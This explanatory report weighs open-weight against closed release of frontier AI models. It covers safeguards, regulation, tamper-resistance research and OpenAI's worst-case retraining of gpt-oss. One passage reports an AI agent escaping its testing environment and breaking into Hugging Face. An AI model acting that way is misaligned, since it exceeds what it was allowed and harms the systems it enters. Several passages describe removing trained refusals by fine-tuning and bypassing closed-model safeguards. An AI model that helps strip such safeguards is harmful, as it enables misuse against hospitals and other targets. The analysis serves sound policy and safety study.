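# Open or closed release of powerful AI models: the arguments on each side, and who should decide

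## What open and closed release mean, and what a regulator can act on

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, and open-weight if the developer publishes them for anyone to download. People argue most about releasing frontier models openly, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, because a model that can find software flaws for the people who repair them can also find them for attackers. Whether a developer should release a given model openly is a separate question from whether the company or a government should decide. A person can favour open release of a particular model and still want a public authority to make the final decision, or oppose it and still trust companies to judge better than legislators.

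### One request, sent to two models

Suppose someone asks a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network. If the model is closed, the request goes to the developer's servers, where several safeguards (measures against misuse) apply. The developer trained the model to decline such requests, and this safeguard is part of the model's weights. Other safeguards operate outside the model. A filter, often a smaller model, scans the request and the answer, a monitoring system keeps a record, and staff can ban the account if the same person keeps rewording the request.

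Now the same person downloads an open-weight model and makes the request on their own machine. The filter, the record and the ban are gone, since they depended on programs and people at the developer's end. The model's trained refusal is in the weights, so it may still refuse at first, but the person can gradually remove that refusal by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that one person's alteration can serve many others, because the altered copy can be passed on. They also warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

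Safeguards on a closed model also block people with legitimate uses for it. In 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but its guardrails blocked the work. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, the company then used an open-weight model from Z.ai to do the analysis on its own infrastructure, which kept the sensitive data in-house.

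### The steps of access

A developer can choose among several levels of release, from letting no outsider use the model to publishing enough for anyone to rebuild it.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Vetted users | Outsiders whom the developer has approved | Outsiders see answers only, unless the developer grants more | The developer | The developer, user by user |
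| Public service | Anyone with an account | Outsiders see answers only | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Anyone with an account | Outsiders see answers, and how their own training examples change them | Customers, within the developer's limits | The developer, customers' versions included |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware, and customers of any host | Anyone can study the weights, though not the data and code behind them | Anyone | Nobody |
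| Full open source | Anyone with the hardware, and customers of any host | Anyone can study the weights, the training code and information about the data | Anyone, and a skilled team could build a near-equivalent | Nobody |

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads training examples and the developer's servers use them to adjust a private version of the model. The customer can then use that version but never holds the weights. The developer can screen the examples beforehand and delete the version afterwards, so outsiders gain some power to alter a model while the developer keeps the power to withdraw it.

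The large change comes when people can download a model's weights. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. Closed models can be withdrawn, sometimes against the developer's wishes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Access returned on 1 July. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) treats the episode as a warning to anyone who depends on a closed model. A similar order could not have recalled copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

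A developer can move a model from a hosted service to downloadable weights quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to the public as a hosted service on 23 October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept to the date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the files on Hugging Face the next morning. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have changed the model or cancelled the release of the weights. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company did cut hacking data in preparation for releasing the weights.

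### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code that trains and runs the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on legal terms that the Initiative has approved. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it completely.

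The Linux Foundation's standard works differently. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a release and sort them into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", needs the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, with the evaluation data.
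- Class I, "Open Science", adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training.

The Linux Foundation's classes measure how complete a release is. A licence either qualifies or does not, and a release that restricts how people may use the weights gets no class. The Linux Foundation's framework and the Open Source Initiative's definition therefore give different results for a common kind of release. If a developer publishes well-documented weights under a permissive licence but withholds its training code, the release qualifies as an Open Model, the Linux Foundation's lowest class, but does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

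Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has public weights but a licence that restricts use. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such releases, quotes a clause that requires a business to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it hosts models for customers and its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in any twelve months. Because such businesses must ask permission, K3 fails the Open Source Initiative's definition whatever Moonshot discloses about its data. It also fails the Linux Foundation's framework. White and colleagues call such models "source-available", and apply the term even to BLOOM, a model from a public research collaboration, because its licence limits what people may do with it. K3 is still an open-weight model, and Willison notes that Moonshot never calls it anything else.

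The clause makes little difference to safety, because it binds hosting companies that honour contracts, while a criminal who has the files can misuse them under any licence. It could matter a good deal in law, because whether a statute favouring "open-source" models covers K3 would depend on whose definition the drafters had in mind.

Few models near the frontier come close to the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found none with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Fuller releases come mostly from research groups. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) names Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in between, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered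 AI, calls releasing weights without the rest "open distribution". For now, the dispute over frontier models is almost entirely about weights.

### Who publishes and who withholds in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 only as a service, and OpenAI does the same with its GPT-6 models, although it published the weights of an older model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights. Several Western companies released weights in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, which Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes as a change of policy, but Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with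 open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The French company Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had one that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. He counted only closed models on public sale, so the gap to the models that laboratories hold privately may be greater.

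### Where a regulator can act

A government that wants to reduce misuse of a model can act at six points: training, testing, release, hosting, use, and liability after harm. Publishing the weights affects some of these much more than others.

Rules on training can require a developer to report a large training run, guard the weights against theft or leave dangerous material out of the data. Rules on testing can require it to measure the model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards before outsiders get access. Rules on release can delay a model, attach conditions or forbid publication. Most of these rules come too late for a model whose weights are already public. The regulator can still test such a model, with better access than a hosted service would allow, because its testers can use the same tools as an attacker. It could then warn hospitals and banks about a bad result,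 but anyone who already has the model would keep it. The regulator could also order Hugging Face to delete the files, which would make new copies harder to find but would not affect existing ones.

The developer usually decides alone whether to release a model openly. Chen reports that Meta said Muse Spark Open had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework, so the company both set the standard and judged the result. In the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, a government decided instead. It acted after the models were in use, but with open weights it would have had to act before release. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should set a lower threshold for the test results that trigger a halt when a model is open-weight, because the controls that would catch misuse later are missing.

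Regulators can still act on the companies that host open models, at least for the largest models. The files of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, and few people own machines that can run it. Most will rent access from a hosting company, and Willison counted seven already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out. These companies have addresses and customer accounts, so a law could require them to run filters and keep records, much as the developer of a closed model does. Tse and colleagues think the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced actors, but those actors are also the most able to buy their own hardware or use a host in another country. The hardware requirement is also falling. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta advertises that the model, which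 has 816 billion parameters, runs on Apple desktop computers.

Rules on how a model is used still apply after its weights are published. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever model the attacker used, and a regulator can set duties for a bank or clinic whether it builds a product on open weights or rents a closed model. But the rules are harder to enforce when someone runs a private copy, because the developer has no record that would help investigators trace an attack to a person.

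Liability also still applies after an open release, but it is harder to say what the developer should be liable for. A court can ask whether the company behind a closed service ignored warnings about a customer, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such customer. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, shows how a duty written for every developer can burden only those that release weights. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required safety certifications covering monitoring and other duties after release. A company that has published its weights cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies, update those copies or prevent their harmful use. The article argues that frontier models with open weights therefore could not have satisfied the bill, which would have banned them in practice.

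Nobel and colleagues want legislators to consider the openness of each part of an AI system separately. They divide a system into eight components, including the training data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives its model) and records of how the system operates, and argue that the law could open or close each one. A regulator could, for example, make the developer of a closed model disclose its records without requiring it to release the weights. This approach gives governments more options for closed models than for open ones, because disclosing data or prompts cannot remove an ability from weights that have already been published.

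## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

The case for keeping a powerful model closed rests on what its developer can still do after release if something goes wrong. The argument has five premises:

1. Some AI models can help people cause grave harm.
2. Safeguards reduce that harm.
3. Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model.
4. Publishing the weights ends that control.
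5. Nobody can undo publication.

If all five premises hold, publishing the weights of a dangerous model permanently removes most of the protection against it. Whether the developer should keep the weights private also depends on whether the harm prevented outweighs what researchers, businesses and defenders would lose, so a person can accept all five premises and still want a particular model published.

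Government testers have produced some of the evidence that models can help with serious harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network that was vulnerable by design, and TechInformed reports that it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. A well-defended network would be harder to attack, and K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

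The same assessment suggests that keeping weights closed protects people only if the company uses its control over the model. K3 helped the testers, without objecting, to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and carry out attacks, although Moonshot still held the weights and could have filtered such requests.

### Five controls, before and after publication

The developer of a closed model can use its records to monitor what an account asks for over weeks. A question about a hospital's remote-login software looks like maintenance, but it looks suspicious if the same account has also asked how to collect a ransom. Developers of open models have no such records, so Tse and colleagues suggest indirect substitutes, such as studying abuse of similar hosted models and inspecting the altered versions that people post publicly. Developers can also hide an identifying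 mark in the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that it is still hard to make such marks both robust and unnoticeable. Even a perfect mark would reveal only which model a file came from, and investigators would still have to find out who was running it.

**Filters.** A developer can tighten a hosted filter without retraining the model, and the change reaches every customer. The developer can also publish a filter alongside open weights, which helps businesses that want one, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone else can easily switch it off. Labels on AI-generated images and text have the same weakness, because a hosted service can add them to everything it produces but the owner of a private copy can leave them out.

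Once weights are public, a developer can no longer ban users who abuse the model. Bans slow abuse more than they end it, because a banned user can open another account. But a developer that controls access can also choose its customers, checking their identities and reserving sensitive abilities for people it trusts. Open release gives everyone access, and they don't need to know how to remove safeguards if someone else has already shared a version without them. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face already carries thousands of model versions with the safeguards removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss.

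The publisher of an open model can post a corrected version, but each business that built on the old one decides whether to switch. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model can therefore persist in many products and cause them to fail together. By contrast, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

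**Withdrawal.** Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could withdraw, with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, wrongly releasing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than wrongly withholding a harmless one. A company that withholds a harmless model can publish it a month later, and the world loses only a month of use. This difference matters more the less anyone knows about a model's dangers. But the same permanence protects users who fear another order like the one against Anthropic.

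### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A safeguard built into the weights is copied with them, so it could in principle survive publication. If such safeguards lasted, the claim that most protection depends on controlling access would be much weaker. Researchers measure tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives when someone who has the weights tries to remove it.

Refusals trained into a model hold up poorly against tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. They excluded any altered model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test, since it would be of little use to an attacker. Tampering could still push all 21 models above 0.74, including five that other researchers had specially hardened.

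Some researchers instead try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning. Inventors of hardening and unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

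#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model might be safer if it had never learned dangerous material. The research group EleutherAI reasons that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even after its refusals are removed. It tested this idea on biology with the UK AI Security Institute. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on about 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). Some models saw all the text. For others, the team first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest version of this filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second program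 reread the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The team then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard set of questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general ability.

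The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard takes under $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues expect that text to be the main obstacle, and note that the harmless research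 collection they used, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering protects much better against people who lack expertise than against those who have it.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text. Developers typically release these models with open weights. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely changed their other abilities. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 for the largest model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further and dispute that the missing information explains the durability of the *Deep Ignorance* models at all.

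A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. An additional safeguard, applied after training, blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker could both supply the passage and retrain the model. The attack's added value is limited because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, though a model that searches and summarises well might still save them a good deal of work.

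The biggest uncertainty is how well filtering works in larger models. Meta's Muse Spark Open is more than a hundred times as large as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. Smaller experiments give conflicting hints about the effect of size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with size, but larger models could regain what they had missed with retraining equal to a smaller share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose with size in protein models.

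In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by periodically training the model on some of the removed documents to make it worse at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. At about one billion parameters, the treated model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This twentyfold gain had grown with each increase in model size, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the original training text.

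#### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so it doesn't suit a developer that wants to sell a virology model to vaccine researchers and a safer one to everybody else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), at AE Studio and Anthropic, tried to get both from a single training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they added a small module to a model for each sensitive field. Training on a virology paper always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared weights. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

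In the main test, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that field, and the developer could choose any of 16 combinations of modules. Training five separately filtered models for comparison took five times as much computing. The method did about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

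The modular model also worked better than filtering when labelling was poor, which matters because no developer can sort all its training text correctly. With half the text unlabelled, filtering let so much through that the resulting model predicted text in the fields it was meant to exclude as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The modular model did as well as one 60% of the way through, which is a clear improvement but still leaves a lot of knowledge in place.

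With this method, a company could publish a model without its sensitive modules and keep the complete version for approved customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the work in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But there is little evidence on how well the removal withstands attempts to reverse it. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and is unsure that it ever will.

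Some harmful knowledge may also be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and worse for narrow topics or general habits such as abusive language. They leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive work, since both draw on much the same knowledge. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro therefore relies on one of the least settled parts of this research.

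No published method comes close to replacing monitoring, filters and bans for a frontier model, but built-in safeguards weaken the claim that protection requires controlling access. A model that lacks a body of knowledge can still lack it after release, at least until someone with the right data trains it back in. The best results are in biology, where that data is hard to assemble.

### Closed models also escape control

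Users bypass closed models' refusals with carefully worded requests, and Anthropic concedes that a determined attacker may get past its refusals and filters. Tse and colleagues add that customers of hosted fine-tuning services can override a closed model's refusals. Still, someone who abuses a closed service has to keep defeating its safeguards, while someone with a private copy has to do so only once. Each request to a closed service passes through the developer's systems, and a developer that notices the trick can block it for everyone. This advantage of closed release shrinks if nobody at the company reviews its records.

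Theft is a more serious objection. A thief who copies a closed model's weights has everything publication would have provided, and the developer's controls do not apply to the stolen copy. Defenders may be worse off than after an open release, because they get no copy and may not know that the attacker has one. Amodei quotes US Vice President JD Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military and surveillance powers.

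How much the risk of theft weakens the case for closure depends on how likely theft is and who the thief would be. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone steals a model's weights and spreads them while the model is still dangerous, keeping it closed would prevent unrestricted copies four times out of five. Closed and open release would be equivalent only if theft were nearly certain. A foreign intelligence service might also keep the stolen weights to itself, leaving ordinary criminals without them. The risk of theft therefore badly weakens the case for closure for anyone who mainly fears hostile states, but much less for those who worry about large numbers of criminals.

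Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's ability without stealing anything, by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Amodei says large-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and that many of the companies doing it publish their weights. Withholding weights may therefore delay the spread of an ability by less than a company hopes.

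Another objection is that a closed model can fail where outsiders cannot see. Researchers who hold the weights can check a developer's claims, and Casper and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's publication of its R1 model with enabling independent safety research close to the frontier. Most outsiders see only a closed model's answers. Those were enough to expose GPT-4o's flattery, but a company could keep quiet about a flaw that was rarer or appeared only in internal use. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began inside a testing environment for OpenAI's models, so closed weights did not prevent it.

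Publishing the weights is one remedy for this secrecy. Another is to let approved researchers and auditors examine them privately, which Tse and colleagues list among the alternatives to full release. The developer could then still withdraw the model, but private access happens only if the company agrees or a law requires it, and a company can choose lenient auditors. Private access can therefore reduce open release's advantage in outside scrutiny, but not easily eliminate it.

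### The same flaw, a week after release

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, one as a hosted service and the other as downloadable weights. A week later, a researcher finds that a certain kind of request makes either model plan a complete attack on a hospital's network.

The company with the hosted service can begin blocking such requests that afternoon. It can search its records for accounts that have already made them, close those accounts and warn the hospitals their users asked about. If the block fails, it can return to an older model or shut the service down. This all assumes the researcher's report reaches someone who acts on it. The company could also quietly fix the flaw and warn no one.

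The open model's publisher can post corrected weights and ask Hugging Face to delete the old ones. Hosting companies can switch to the new version, and outside researchers can work on a better repair without anyone's permission. Most honest users might have the corrected model within weeks. But someone planning an attack has good reason to keep the old file, and the publisher cannot tell how many people are doing so or which hospitals they plan to target. A worst-case test before release might have caught the flaw, but if the test missed it, the publisher cannot fix or recall the copies those people keep.

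If a thief had taken the closed model's weights on the third day, its developer could not stop that thief either, but it could still stop everyone else. The possibility of trickery and theft therefore makes the difference between the two releases smaller, but does not eliminate it.

The difference between open and closed models is much smaller when the people running the open copies want a flaw fixed as much as the publisher does. Suppose an open model and a closed, hosted one both sometimes give nurses the wrong dose of a drug. Some clinics will install the open model's repair late, as they do with ordinary software updates, but none will refuse it on purpose. The closed model's developer can still fix the fault for everyone at once, but a clinic with good engineers might repair its own open copy before that developer had accepted that its model was at fault.

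## What a test before release can prevent

A developer that plans to keep a model closed can continue to test and fix it after release. Before release, testers measure the model's dangerous abilities and try to get past its safeguards, and the developer fixes what they find. Once the service opens, the developer watches how people use it, tests again when something looks wrong, and can withdraw the model if repairs fail. The first test still matters because it shapes which filters run on the first day and what the monitoring staff look for.

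If the developer is going to publish the weights, the same test is anyone's last chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation. Later tests can still help the developer improve its next model. But Tse and colleagues accept that a developer who decides after publication that a model is unacceptably dangerous can only turn to defences outside the model.

### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

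Testers of a closed model can examine the version that customers will use, with its filters and refusals in place. An open model can be changed by anyone who downloads it after the test. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training. Users can therefore turn a model that passed its test into one that would have failed, and nobody has to test the altered version before using it.

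Refusal rates are a poor guide to how much harm an open model could do. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that wants to run Beam as published. But to learn what an attacker could do with a retrained copy, a developer needs a worst-case test, in which testers remove the model's refusals and then try to get as much dangerous help from it as they can.

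How hard testers should try depends on which attackers they have in mind. Tse and colleagues describe attackers ranging from ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others, to organisations with as much money and expertise as the developer. Even a company that worries mainly about amateurs has to consider the most capable attackers, because amateurs can use the altered copies that experts post. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers write down the attacker's assumed skills, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. Otherwise a company could report a reassuring result without anyone noticing that it had tested against a weak attacker.

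Few models need such an expensive test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others. A simulated attack by a well-funded team is worth the money for the largest of these models but not for the smallest.

An open model also needs a wider safety margin. Suppose a company decides not to release any model that attackers could get to score above 60 on a test of dangerous skill, and the test can be wrong by 5 points. The company might release a closed model that scores 55, because it can check later whether anyone is getting more dangerous skill out of it. If fine-tuning could add 10 points, the limit for an open model should be 45. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models, because nobody knows how long the built-in safeguards will last,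 and they want developers to report that uncertainty. The right margin also depends on conditions outside the model, so Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) considers whether defenders are ready, alongside tests of the company's Inkling model.

Finally, the developer of an open model has to forecast, before release, what the model will be able to do with the tools of two or three years later. The published weights stay the same, but people will find better ways to fine-tune them and write better software for running them as agents. These gains can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that on some agent tasks the way testers set up a model made much more difference than which version they used. A closed model's developer can instead test again whenever better tools appear, and tighten its filters if the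 results are worse. An open model's developer could make a rough forecast by taking a model it published two years ago and measuring how much better that model performs with today's tools.

### The cost of missing a danger

A hypothetical example shows how much more depends on the test when a release is open. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the test before release has a 10% chance of missing it. If the testers find the ability, the developer holds the model back. If they miss it, the developer releases the model. A closed model then stays dangerous for 60 days, until the company notices the misuse and withdraws it. An open model stays dangerous for 1,095 days, or three years, until defences catch up, perhaps because software makers have repaired the kinds of flaw it can exploit. The expected exposure is the chance of a miss multiplied by the number of dangerous days:

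- Closed: 0.10 × 60 = 6 days
- Open: 0.10 × 1,095 = 109.5 days

A better test, with a 5% chance of missing the ability, would cut exposure from 6 days to 3 for the closed model and from about 110 days to about 55 for the open one. The same money spent on testing therefore prevents about eighteen times as many days of exposure when the release is open. To bring the open model's exposure down to 6 days, testers could miss the ability only about once in 180 tries.

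The inputs are invented, and changing them can alter the comparison a good deal.

| Change to the example | Closed model: expected days | Open model: expected days |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 109.5 |
| The closed model's developer takes a year to notice the misuse | 36.5 | 109.5 |
| Defences catch up in 180 days | 6 | 18 |
| There is a one-in-five chance that a thief copies and spreads the closed weights on the first day | 26.7 | 109.5 |
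| The developer ignores half of its testers' warnings | 33 | 602 |

The most disputed input is how long an open model stays dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a company published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones, other companies might therefore publish equally dangerous models four to seven months later. Counting only the days before that happens would give a dangerous period of roughly 120 to 210 days and an expected exposure of 12 to 21 days.

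The danger per day also differs between closed and open models. A closed model's filters may stop some of the misuse during its 60 days, but anyone with an account can use a hosted service at once, while few people can run the largest open models themselves. The example also leaves out false alarms. A stricter test will hold back more harmless models, and researchers and businesses will lose the use of them.

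Even an accurate test protects people only if someone is willing to act on a bad result, as the last row of the table shows. If the developer releases the model after half of its testers' warnings, the chance that a dangerous model is released rises from 10% to 55%, because the testers miss 10% of dangerous models and the developer releases half of the 90% that they catch.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

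Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tested the worst case by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions, to be as dangerous as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and the ability to collect specialist data, who could retrain a strong model but not build one from scratch.

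Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, and they rewarded answers that complied. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests such as graduate-level science questions.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned, because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing greatly improves results on tests of biological risk. It used both public question sets and its own data for the training. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

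For hacking, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a web browser and a command line with hacking tools installed, but blocked sites that carried solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use in the final test.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level in the company's internal risk policy at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not retrain them.

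One result shows why a company has to test a model with its refusals removed, and not only the version it plans to publish. A set of questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific covers how to create a biological threat, from the first idea to its release. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

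The other biology results were less alarming. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin.

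Retraining raised the model's score on the professional hacking challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker using their own computers to search public code for flaws might accept making that many attempts, but so many against a live network would be hard to hide.

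According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used these results to assess whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights but not the retrained versions.

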